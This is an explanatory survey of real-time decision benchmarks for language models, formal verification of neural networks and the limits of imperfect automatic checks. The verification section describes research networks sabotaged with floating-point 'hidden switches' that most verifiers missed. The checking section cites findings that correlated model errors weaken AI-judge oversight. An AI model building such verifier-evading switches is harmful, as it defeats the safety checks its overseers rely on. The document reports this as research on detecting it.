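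Astra did much better when it could write programs, solving 31% of the games at normal speed. On the rotating keyboard, its program found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Astra did its slow reasoning while writing the program, which then handled the part that required speed. This works only if the model can anticipate what the program will need and the program can read the screen reliably.

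Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, found that pausing a game while models respond can change which model scores higher. They compared Jev with GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, on six types of game. GPT-6.1-sol scored higher in five of the six when the games were paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 13.51 for Jev. Fast responses did not guarantee high scores, since several models that responded in under half a second scored below 8. The best of the 13 models tested averaged only 16.62. All 13 received written descriptions of the game, so they avoided the delay and errors of interpreting images.

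### Seconds or tokens?

A model's response time determines whether a real system meets its deadline, but it varies with the provider, the hardware, the network and demand from other users at that moment. A result measured in seconds may therefore not hold a month later. Barazandeh and colleagues collected their medium-effort answers about 13 hours after their low-effort ones, and note that the provider's service could have changed in between.

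A simulated world can advance in real time or by a fixed amount for every token the model writes. *REALTIME-BENCH* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods, along with a paused clock, on 50 tasks such as bidding in a live auction or steering a snake. With the wall clock, the task advanced by the time the model actually took. With the token clock, it advanced one second for every 64 tokens. With the paused clock, the task stopped until the model responded.

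| Model, high effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Much of the loss remains under the token clock, so these models fail partly because they write more than the task leaves time for, and not only because the service is slow. The size of the loss depends on the chosen number of tokens per second, though. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 30% of tasks at 32 tokens per second and in 62% when tokens took no time.

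When the clock was paused, higher reasoning effort helped all six models that Tang and colleagues tested. When the clock was running, the effect was mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 16% to 8% under the wall clock, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 44% to 30% under the token clock. But Kimi-K3 rose from 24% to 36% under the token clock, so for that model the benefit of longer reasoning outweighed the delay.

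The choice of clock can also change how models rank. Two models designed for live conversation came third and joint fourth of six under the wall clock at high effort, but fifth and sixth under the token clock. Their advantage appears to come more from fast service than from better decisions. That advantage still matters when choosing a model for use today, because users experience the delay in seconds.

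A token clock gives every token the same duration, although a larger model usually takes longer per token on the same hardware, and different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. It also leaves out time spent waiting in queues. Tang and colleagues assume a speed of 64 tokens per second, at which an answer of 1,400 tokens takes 22 seconds. At the speeds measured on the Qwen3-8B server, the same answer would take 39 seconds with 8 requests and 80 seconds with 56, plus the wait for the first token.

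For one model on one service, the number of tokens can predict the time taken very well. Wen and colleagues, who also measured time in tokens for their three games, found that time increased almost perfectly linearly with tokens on DeepSeek's service, at about 0.047 seconds per token. Their standard allowance of 8,000 tokens per move therefore takes about six minutes. When they checked their results in real time, the snake moved one square every six minutes, so the test provides little evidence about tasks that need a response within a second.

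Tang and colleagues also used an AI judge to classify 2,326 failed runs under the wall clock. In 19% of them, the model reasoned for too long. In the board game Gomoku, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the 10-second limit in its reasoning, but kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds to make its first move. In another 13%, the model acted when it should have waited or waited when it should have acted, and in 9% it missed a change on the screen. Three models with no adjustable effort setting almost never reasoned for too long, but mistimed actions accounted for 26.1% of their failures, about twice the share among the other models' failures.

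### Pairing a fast model with a slow one

Slow models tend to run out of time and fast ones tend to misjudge, so a system could run both. It would then need a rule for what to do when their answers differ.

With a single deadline, Barazandeh and colleagues would use the thinking answer if it is on time, the fast answer if only that is on time, and the fallback if neither is. On recorded answers, this rule earned 0.0077 points more per decision than the better of the two modes at each deadline, at 1.78 times the price of thinking alone. The gains were largest at deadlines of 2.1 and 4 seconds, but a live trial at those two deadlines gave results too uncertain to confirm them.

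When decisions stay in force, a slow answer may arrive after the fast model has responded to newer information. Lin and Wang compared two rules for this case. One always replaces the current decision with the slow answer. The other, the freshness rule, does so only if the current decision isn't based on newer information.

With updates every 2 seconds, Jev alone was right 59.5% of the time. Adding corrections from Terra at low effort raised accuracy to 61.6% under the first rule and 62.0% under the second. With updates every second, unrestricted corrections lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 49.4%, because accurate but outdated answers replaced current ones. The freshness rule left accuracy at 56.7%. Terra typically needed 2.1 seconds, and by then Jev had usually answered a newer question, so the rule discarded nearly all corrections.

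The fast model must also be reasonably accurate. Lin and Wang paired several fast models with the same slow model, Terra without reasoning, under the freshness rule. Terra alone averaged 55.5% in-force accuracy.

| Fast model | Its accuracy ignoring time | Average in-force accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-27B | 72.6% | 66.8% |
| Jev | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| DJev | 23.1% | 47.0% |
| Kev-4B | 22.1% | 43.8% |

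The last two pairs did worse than Terra alone. A poor fast model answers each new situation first, and its wrong answer can replace an older decision that was still right. The best pair in the study, the fast model Perplexity Decider with GPT-6 Astra, reached 69.5%, so it applied a wrong decision, or none, about 30% of the time.

Lin and Wang calculated these results from separate recordings, and two models running together could slow each other down, though not necessarily by much. On the Qwen3-8B server, switching 42 of the background requests from fast to thinking delayed the fast answers by only 0.15 seconds on average. Sharing a processor affects slow answers much more, as the burst test showed.

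The pairs described so far exchange only finished answers, but AgileThinker, proposed by Wen and colleagues, also uses unfinished reasoning. A slow model plans continuously from an earlier position in the game. Toward the end of each move's time, a fast model reads the current position and whatever the slow model has written so far, then chooses the move. The fast model always decides, and its prompt describes the plan as advice, so conflicts are simple to settle.

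Across the three games, AgileThinker's average score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as the time per move shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, while the planner's fell almost to zero. The fast model alone scored about 0.39 throughout. The pair did not win everywhere:

| Snake, medium difficulty | Fast model alone | Slow planner alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens per move | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
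| 8,000 tokens per move | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 4,000 tokens per move | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

When the planner had plenty of time, it could usually finish while its plan was still valid, and the fast model's decisions only made the result worse. When it had very little time, its advice was probably too old or incomplete to be useful.

The pair's performance also depends on when the fast model starts within each move. It has no time to use the plan if it starts too late, and it misses the planner's latest reasoning if it starts too early. With 8,000 tokens per move, the best allowance for the fast model was about 5,000 tokens in a traffic-crossing game and about 2,000 in the other two games. When the two models had to share limited computing capacity, their combined score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in the traffic game and from 0.92 to 0.85 in a cooking game, but the pair still beat either model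 alone.

AgileThinker also needs access to the slow model's reasoning, which many commercial providers hide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fast model could read only finished plans. In the traffic game, the pair scored 0.31 at 8,000 tokens per move, compared with 0.25 for the planner alone, but had no advantage at 16,000 tokens or more.

### Using the slow model beforehand

A slow model can also help without taking part in the live decision. Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher for Jev between games:

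1. Jev plays a set of practice games at normal speed.
2. The teacher studies the failures and tries other moves from saved positions, with the game slowed or paused.
3. The teacher drafts written instructions, Jev tries them at normal speed, and the teacher revises them.
4. Jev plays a separate set of games with the new instructions, which replace the old ones only if the average score improves.

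After two rounds, Jev's average score on new games of the same six types rose from 13.51 to 24.19. The whole process cost about $24, and Jev did not need to call the teacher while playing. The practice seems to have been essential, since instructions written from the failures alone left the average at 13.08 after one round. The final instructions also raised the average scores of three other models, although one, StartLux 27B, did worse in two of the six games.

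This approach moves the slow reasoning to a time when delay does little harm, but it depends on returning to a saved position and trying again. A laboratory can't restart a spoiled reaction from the moment before the mistake, so the teacher would need an accurate simulation to practice on.

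## How long does it take to prove that a neural network behaves safely?

Proving a single property of a neural network can take from a few milliseconds to several days, and some attempts never finish. The time depends mainly on the network, the range of inputs the proof has to cover and the strength of the guarantee. Engineers can often do this work before the system goes into use, so it doesn't delay the system's decisions.

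### The verification question

A verification question specifies a network, a region of possible inputs and a property of the output. The verifier must determine whether every input in the region gives an output with that property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one widely used set of questions about ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and scores five possible advisories. A property might be that the network never advises "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

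For image classifiers, the property to prove is usually robustness, which means that all images differing from a given photograph by no more than a small amount get the same label. Testing alone can't prove this, because even a small region around the photograph contains far too many images to try.

### Bounds and splits

The tiny network ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) shows how a verifier works. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. This holds because, for any *x*, one term is 0 and the other is at most 1.

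Bound propagation calculates the range of each part of a network from the ranges of the parts before it. In its simplest form, it finds that each term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. An output of 2 would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the ranges don't record that both terms depend on the same *x*. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the verifier has to return "unknown".

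Branch-and-bound splits the region into smaller pieces and calculates the bounds again for each one:

| Range of *x* | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(−*x*) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Neither half can exceed 1.5, and together they cover the whole region, so the proof is finished. The position of the split matters because a split at 0.7 would leave the piece from −1 to 0.7 with an upper bound of 1.7, and that piece would need splitting again. Splitting cannot prove a false property, so verifiers also search for counterexamples. For example, *x* = 1 would disprove the property "at most 0.9".

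Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (1 + *x*)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. These two linear bounds add up to 1, so a verifier that propagates linear bounds instead of ranges proves the property in one step. The best tools use linear bounds, but in larger networks even these bounds are often too loose.

Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of possible cases, just as each doubtful road did for the ambulance. The 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network could produce up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. A verifier can split the input ranges instead, which works well when there are only five inputs. But a small color image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each one would create more than 10⁹²⁴ pieces. In practice, a verifier has to check only a tiny fraction of these cases, because one good bound can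 settle a large group of them at once, but the number is hard to predict in advance.

### Faster methods and weaker guarantees

An incomplete verifier can save time by calculating bounds once and stopping. If it is sound, its proofs are as strong as those of a complete verifier, but it returns "unknown" more often.

Some incomplete methods are fast enough to use while a system is running. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a check based on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Suppose the top label's score is 0.8 ahead of the next, this lead can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input, and the region being checked extends 0.3 units from the original image. The lead can then shrink by at most 0.6, so the label can't change within the region. The check is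 quick because it uses the same constants for every image. But these constants must hold even where the network is most sensitive, so the check also rejects many images that are in fact safe.

A verifier can also give a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose it tests 10,000 random inputs from the region and the property holds for all of them. If the property failed on 0.03% of the region or more, the test would have had about a 95% chance of finding a failure. At a millisecond per input, this takes 10 seconds, however many ReLUs the network has. But the property could still fail on a smaller share of the region, and those could be the inputs an attacker would look for.

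| Method | Time per question | What a "safe" answer establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-bound | Seconds to days, sometimes never finishes | The property holds throughout the region |
| One round of linear bounds (GPUPoly) | 0.1–0.6 s | The same, but "unknown" is more common |
| Lipschitz check | 0.002–0.016 s, after 5–192 s of preparation per network | The label stays the same within the stated distance |
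| Random sampling | 10 s in the example above | The property probably holds in nearly all of the region |

The middle two rows come from Murray's experiments. GPUPoly ran on a data-center graphics processor and the Lipschitz check ran on a laptop, so the difference in computing effort is larger than the difference in running time.

### What the best tools can prove

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verification tools on rented machines of equal cost. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks, each a set of related questions. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each question, and the limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours.

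The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, or 95.4%. The next two tools, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, solved 90.3% and 77.5%. The unsolved questions include those where a tool timed out, crashed or answered "unknown", all of which score zero. Kaulen and colleagues do not give a separate total for timeouts.

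The overall figure overstates how easy verification is, because 40% of the questions concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). All 124 questions that α,β-CROWN did not solve involved image classifiers. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks, including two from a second track.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per question | Solved |
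|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | At most 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, VGG-16, had a perfect result, but some of its questions allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers were about 1,800 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The benchmark's designers also removed the vision transformer questions that a basic method could easily prove. They filtered the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet questions in a similar way, so a random selection of questions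 would probably give higher scores.

The way a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. A program called ReluSplitter makes verification harder by rewriting a network without changing the function it computes. On a benchmark that mixed rewritten networks with their originals, the verifier α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the questions and another verifier, PyRAT, solved 35%.

The next edition was larger. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 13 tools competed on 3,618 questions with a combined time limit of 147.5 hours, or about two and a half minutes per question. α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The largest network tested was still VGG-16. A deliberately simple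 entry, which searched briefly for a counterexample and then computed linear bounds without splitting, came ninth.

### When verifiers are wrong

A correct result in VNN-COMP earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores 0. If a tool has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worthwhile only if

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0

which means that *p* must be above 93.75%. In practice, the threshold for answering "safe" can be lower. The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so they penalize a false "safe" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If that happens half the time, a wrong answer costs an average of 70 points, and the threshold falls to 87.5%. A tool also can't score below zero on a benchmark, so once it has lost enough points there, further mistakes cost nothing.

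The organizers check a counterexample by running the network on the proposed input to see whether it breaks the property. This proved difficult because rounding can give slightly different results on different hardware. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed a discrepancy of one part in a million.

| Tool | Questions solved, small discrepancy allowed | Wrong results, exact rule | Wrong results, small discrepancy allowed |
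|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,425 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,090 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,854 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,082 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,057 | 55 | 437 |

The totals for wrong results also include missing counterexamples.

Most of the errors by NeuralSAT and CORA came from SoundnessBench, a set of 50 questions with hidden counterexamples, so the correct answer is always that the property fails. NeuralSAT answered "safe" 12 times and CORA 18 times. The exact rule gave them points for these answers. When the organizers allowed the small discrepancy, NeuralSAT's total on the benchmark fell from 420 points to −1,500 and CORA's from 180 to −2,700. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team designed the benchmark.

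SobolBox is unsound by design. It tests a spread of inputs, searches near those that produce the most extreme outputs, and may report "safe" if it finds no violation. On the sentence classifiers, it reported "safe" 816 times, and counterexamples from other tools refuted 403 of those results under the more lenient rule.

NNV returned "safe" for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 questions. That put it first on the benchmark under the exact rule, but allowing the small discrepancy showed that 19 of those answers were wrong. NNV's probabilistic mode for large networks may explain these errors.

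A tool with no recorded errors could still be unsound, because a false "safe" verdict goes unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

The 2026 rules require a counterexample to meet the limits on the input exactly. A counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001 earns full points, but the organizers can't use it to penalize a tool that answered "safe". Two tools can therefore still give opposite answers to a borderline question without either losing points.

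### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Rounding can also undermine a proof, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic but deployed networks round. Even at a fixed precision, the order of operations can change the result. If a single-precision program adds up 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it again, the result is 512. If it starts with 2²⁴, adds the ones one at a time and then subtracts 2²⁴, rounding discards each 1 and the result is 0.

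Szász and colleagues used sums like this as hidden switches in networks that read handwritten digits. One network labeled 98.11% of the test images correctly in seven combinations of software, hardware and batch size (the number of images processed together), but only 0.11% in an eighth. Six of the ten verifier configurations they tested missed this switch. All ten missed both a switch that depended on numerical precision and the switch that was hardest to detect, although none of the eight combinations triggered the latter.

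Szász and colleagues prove that simple range bounds remain valid if the verifier uses the same precision and the same fixed order of operations as the deployed program. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next, and they don't offer a solution for that case.

These networks were sabotaged, so Murray also looked for failures in ordinary ones. He tested a certifier whose code had been formally verified but which assumed that the network used exact arithmetic. For three normally trained image classifiers, his search found false certificates only for changes to the image of about two millionths of a unit or less, and none for changes of the usual size, 0.141 to 0.3. He then added large numbers to one layer of each network and subtracted their effect in the next, which makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic but greatly increases the rounding error. His search then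 refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates for changes of the usual size, although each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

His repair adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz check. In the earlier example, the lead was 0.8 and could shrink by 0.6, so the certificate remains valid only if rounding can account for less than 0.2. A more precise version of the allowance, which also runs the network in double precision, takes 5 to 16 milliseconds per input, compared with 2 to 8 for the basic version. The main drawback of the repair is that fewer images get a certificate. The table shows the percentage of test images that each method both certified and labeled correctly.

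| Images | Lipschitz check, exact arithmetic | Lipschitz check, rounding included | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, rounding included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.4% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 36.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |

GPUPoly had an easier task because its region was smaller, and Murray's comparison didn't count all of the rounding error against it. Both methods kept all their certificates when the network itself used double precision, but neither could certify anything in half precision, where rounding errors are much larger. Murray's program handles only fully connected networks, a simple type in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

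### How far this is from language models

A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times as large as VGG-16 and over 900,000 times as large as the vision transformers in the table, and the best tool solved only 62.5% of the questions about those transformers. Murray notes that researchers have applied Lipschitz checks to models with billions of parameters, but these checks show only that a label won't change if the input changes slightly. For a chatbot, it usually matters more whether an answer is true or harmful, and nobody has a precise formula for that, so size is not the only obstacle.

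Verifiers currently have to leave out much of a system, as the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP show. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then sorts the lists into two classes, for example to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. To set up a verification problem, the designers reword a sentence in several ways and draw a box around the resulting lists. The verifier proves that the small network puts everything in the box in the right class. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new wording could fall outside the box.

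The small network can still be useful as a filter in front of a larger model, but proving that the filter works does not prove that the larger model's answers are safe.

### What a proof saves at decision time

If a proof covers every situation the system could face, the system doesn't need to check that property again when it makes a decision. The time limits for all 186 ACAS Xu questions add up to six hours, or about two milliseconds per decision over ten million decisions, and none of that time delays an advisory. If the proof covers only part of the input range, the program also has to confirm that the current input is in that part, which for ACAS Xu means comparing five numbers with their limits.

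Robustness proofs for images save much less time. Each proof covers only a single image and small changes to it, so every new scene needs a new proof. Branch-and-bound, with a limit of 100 seconds, is far too slow for a moving car. A Lipschitz check could fit between two frames, but the car would need a fallback for images the check can't certify.

A proof made in advance also applies only to the network it was made for. Retraining changes the network's parameters, so engineers generally have to repeat the proof before they release the new version. If they retrain the network every day, a six-hour proof takes up a quarter of the time between versions.

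## How far can a quick, imperfect check be trusted?

A quick check can make an unreliable system much more reliable, but only up to a limit set by the wrong answers it lets through. Generating more answers to choose from does not raise that limit. Nobody can yet verify a whole language model in advance, so a system built on one has to check each answer before the deadline.

### Why checking is often easier than finding

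Any check can also be used to find answers, by trying candidates until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that the gap between finding and checking therefore comes from the work of searching. Checking one candidate can take far less work than finding it, as with the ambulance routes. Nobody knows whether a program can always avoid a long search, a question known as P versus NP.

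Checking an answer can also be harder than finding one. Proving that an order is the best one means ruling out all the others. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of drawing two networks with different patterns of connections, a task with many right answers. Anyone can do it, for instance by giving one network an extra link, but no known method can quickly tell in every case whether two given networks have the same pattern. If a question has only one right answer, checking can't be much harder than finding, because the checker can work out the answer and compare.

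Language models seem to check some work better than they produce it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged each step of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and they consistently judged more steps correctly than they had got right. However, a checker that approved every step would judge exactly as many correctly as were right, so a small margin would be weak evidence of skill. The advantage may be smaller for facts, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it from memory. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment that found no gap between how well Qwen-2 answered factual questions and how well it checked answers, but argues that such gaps do exist for facts.

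### Four kinds of automatic check

| Check | Typical time | What a pass establishes | A wrong answer that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | Milliseconds | The answer has the required form | A real street in the wrong town |
| Unit tests | Under a second for a short function, minutes for a large program | The program works on the tested inputs | A program that fails on other inputs |
| A second model's judgment | Under a second to minutes | The second model found no error | A mistake that both models find plausible |
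| Machine-checked proof | Minutes to hours to write, usually far less to check | The program meets its written specification on every permitted input | A program that meets the wrong specification |

Checks lower in the table generally take more resources, but the strength of the middle two depends on how they are set up. A judge needs the right information. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the best judge without the source material had a balanced accuracy of 0.587 (guessing gives 0.5), while the worst judge with it reached 0.775.

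Tests can be weak too, especially when a model writes them. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran model-written tests on 619 software repair tasks. The best setup produced tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on a known repair in 59.29% of tasks. The tests also accepted the other correct repairs and rejected the incorrect ones in only 9.21% of all tasks.

A system can save time by running the quickest check first. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) used a quick filter to remove broken programs and then had a model rank the rest. This processed programs 11.64 times as fast as running the full test suite, with 8.26% lower accuracy.

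### The arithmetic of false accepts

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and a check passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Of 100 proposals, 20 are right and 80 are wrong, and the check passes all 20 right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Of the 24 accepted answers, 20 are right, or 83%. In general, if *p* is the share of proposals that are right, *τ* the share of right answers that pass and *f* the share of wrong answers that pass, then

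share of accepted answers that are right = pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. If the system generates up to *N* proposals and uses the first that passes, its chance of delivering a right answer is this share multiplied by the chance that anything passes:

| Attempts allowed | At least one proposal is right | The system delivers a right answer |
|---|---|---|
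| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 62% |
| 10 | 89% | 78% |
| 20 | 99% | 83% |

After 20 attempts, a right answer almost certainly exists, but the system still delivers a wrong one about 17% of the time.

The result is worse if some questions are harder than others. Suppose the model is right 38% of the time on half of the questions and 2% of the time on the other half, so its average is still 20%. With one attempt, 83% of accepted answers are right. With unlimited attempts, every question eventually gets an accepted answer, but only 61% of those answers are right. Most of the extra attempts go to the hard questions, where 71% of accepted answers are wrong.

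### The limits of resampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) first described this ceiling for language models that keep trying until an answer passes a check. It used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, and accepted programs that passed the original unit tests. Much larger test suites, which the system could not use, showed which accepted programs were correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task, and all wrote 50 per MBPP task.

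Accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match it.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false accept a penalty between 0 and 8, and did not count the computing used. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. When it was high enough, the best limit was zero. The best limit also varied by model, and was much higher for the Code Llama models when the penalty was low. In the mixed example above, the best limit also falls as the penalty rises. It is six attempts if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the value of a right one, and one attempt if the penalty is four times that value. At eight times, the system should not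 use the model at all.

A check's false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers it passes, can be far too low for a stronger model if it was measured on that model's predecessor. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalyzed public data from 17 models and found that the HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B but 31% of those by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs are still at least as reliable, because it writes far fewer wrong ones. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the weaker one 10%, then at these rates 97% of the stronger model's accepted programs are right, compared with 88% of the weaker one's.

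Newer coding agents also benefit from weak tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 11,041 program repairs by the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. All the repairs had passed the original tests. Language models wrote new tests for code that the original tests missed, then wrote plausible but wrong repairs and added tests to reject them.

The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the repairs and cut the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, a program had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 repairs that lacked the conversion passed. Some of the other rejections could be mistakes, because models wrote the new tests and voted on which altered repairs were wrong.

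### When a second check helps

If a second check also passes 5% of wrong answers, but its errors are independent of the first check's, only 0.25% of wrong answers pass both. Of 100 proposals, that leaves 20 right answers and 0.2 wrong ones, so 99% of accepted answers are right. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, it passes the same 4 wrong answers, and the share stays at 83%. If it catches half of them, the share is 91%. A designer therefore needs to know how often the second check catches errors that the first one missed, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

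Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors coincide more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Using a different type of model may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models such as Jev and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

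Iyengar measured the effect of extra judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B. A third of its 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the system's success rate barely changed. On GPQA's science questions, most judges rejected most wrong answers, so voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 points when the system had 64 answers to choose from.

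More tests don't help much either if they all rest on the same misunderstanding. *Verification Trap* (2026) gave models programming tasks with a false premise and used model-written tests to choose among 64 programs. Going from 5 tests to 30 hardly changed how often the tests led to a wrong program when a right one was available. A check that uses different evidence, such as running the program on real data, is more likely to catch the error.

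### How long machine-checked proofs take

A proof assistant such as Lean lets a person or a model write a mathematical statement and its proof in a precise language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks every step. Unless the kernel has a bug, it never accepts an invalid proof, so false positives don't limit how much resampling can help. A model can keep trying until a proof passes or time runs out.

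In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report results from a tool made by their company, Asymptotic. They turned the specifications of 1,007 short contest programs into 1,325 theorems, with at least one per specification. Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. While 90% took less than 8.4 minutes, the slowest took 70 minutes. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and the model revised the rest using the error messages.

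Earlier results were far lower. *VeriContest* (2026), which introduced the problems, reports that the best of ten models proved only 13.82% of the programs. Those models had one attempt and no feedback, and wrote proofs for a different verifier, Verus. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the Verus task with up to ten attempts, it proved 49 of the 50 programs with the longest reference proofs, but only 18 on the first attempt. Feedback helped, although the model may also have been trained on the published Verus proofs.

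In another run, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, and Opus 5.5 then tried the 179 that Luna failed to prove. This cut the recorded cost from $1,792 to $643, but the median time per proof rose to 32 minutes, partly because of interruptions to the run.

Proofs about larger software are harder to find. *KVerus* (2026), an earlier tool, succeeded on 51.0% of tasks from whole Rust code repositories, where a proof may depend on code in many files.

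Mathematics shows a similar spread. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave models a simple loop for writing Lean proofs and revising them after errors. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for university students in one run each, and the other two with extra attempts, at an average cost of about $18 per problem. In January, the best system listed in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) had solved 668 at an average of $68. On 23 harder theorems, at the level of doctoral exams, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 11 with a four-hour limit per theorem and 14 without that limit. The longest successful attempt in any of the experiments took 95 hours.

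At these speeds, a model could prove a short program correct before releasing it, but a system that controls a moving machine would need the proof in advance or a much simpler check.

### A valid proof of the wrong specification

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what its author wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires a result of at least 0, a program that always returns 0 passes with a valid proof, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Trying more programs doesn't help, because the verifier checks each one against the same faulty specification.

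The specification can also be missing. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing verified programs. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the model's HumanEval solutions, but 94.7% of those stated no condition that the result had to meet. For these, the verifier had proved only more basic properties, such as that the program would finish.

Their own method requires every part of a program to have such a condition. Even so, 11.5% of the fully verified programs in one benchmark and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one possible cause, but errors in the tests or in translating the programs could also explain some failures.

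A specification can also leave out speed. In *AxDafny* (2026), a model produced verified solutions to 75 of 100 easy contest problems. When these were translated into Python, only 32 passed the original tests, while 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. None failed because of a wrong result, so the proofs may have been correct for everything they covered.

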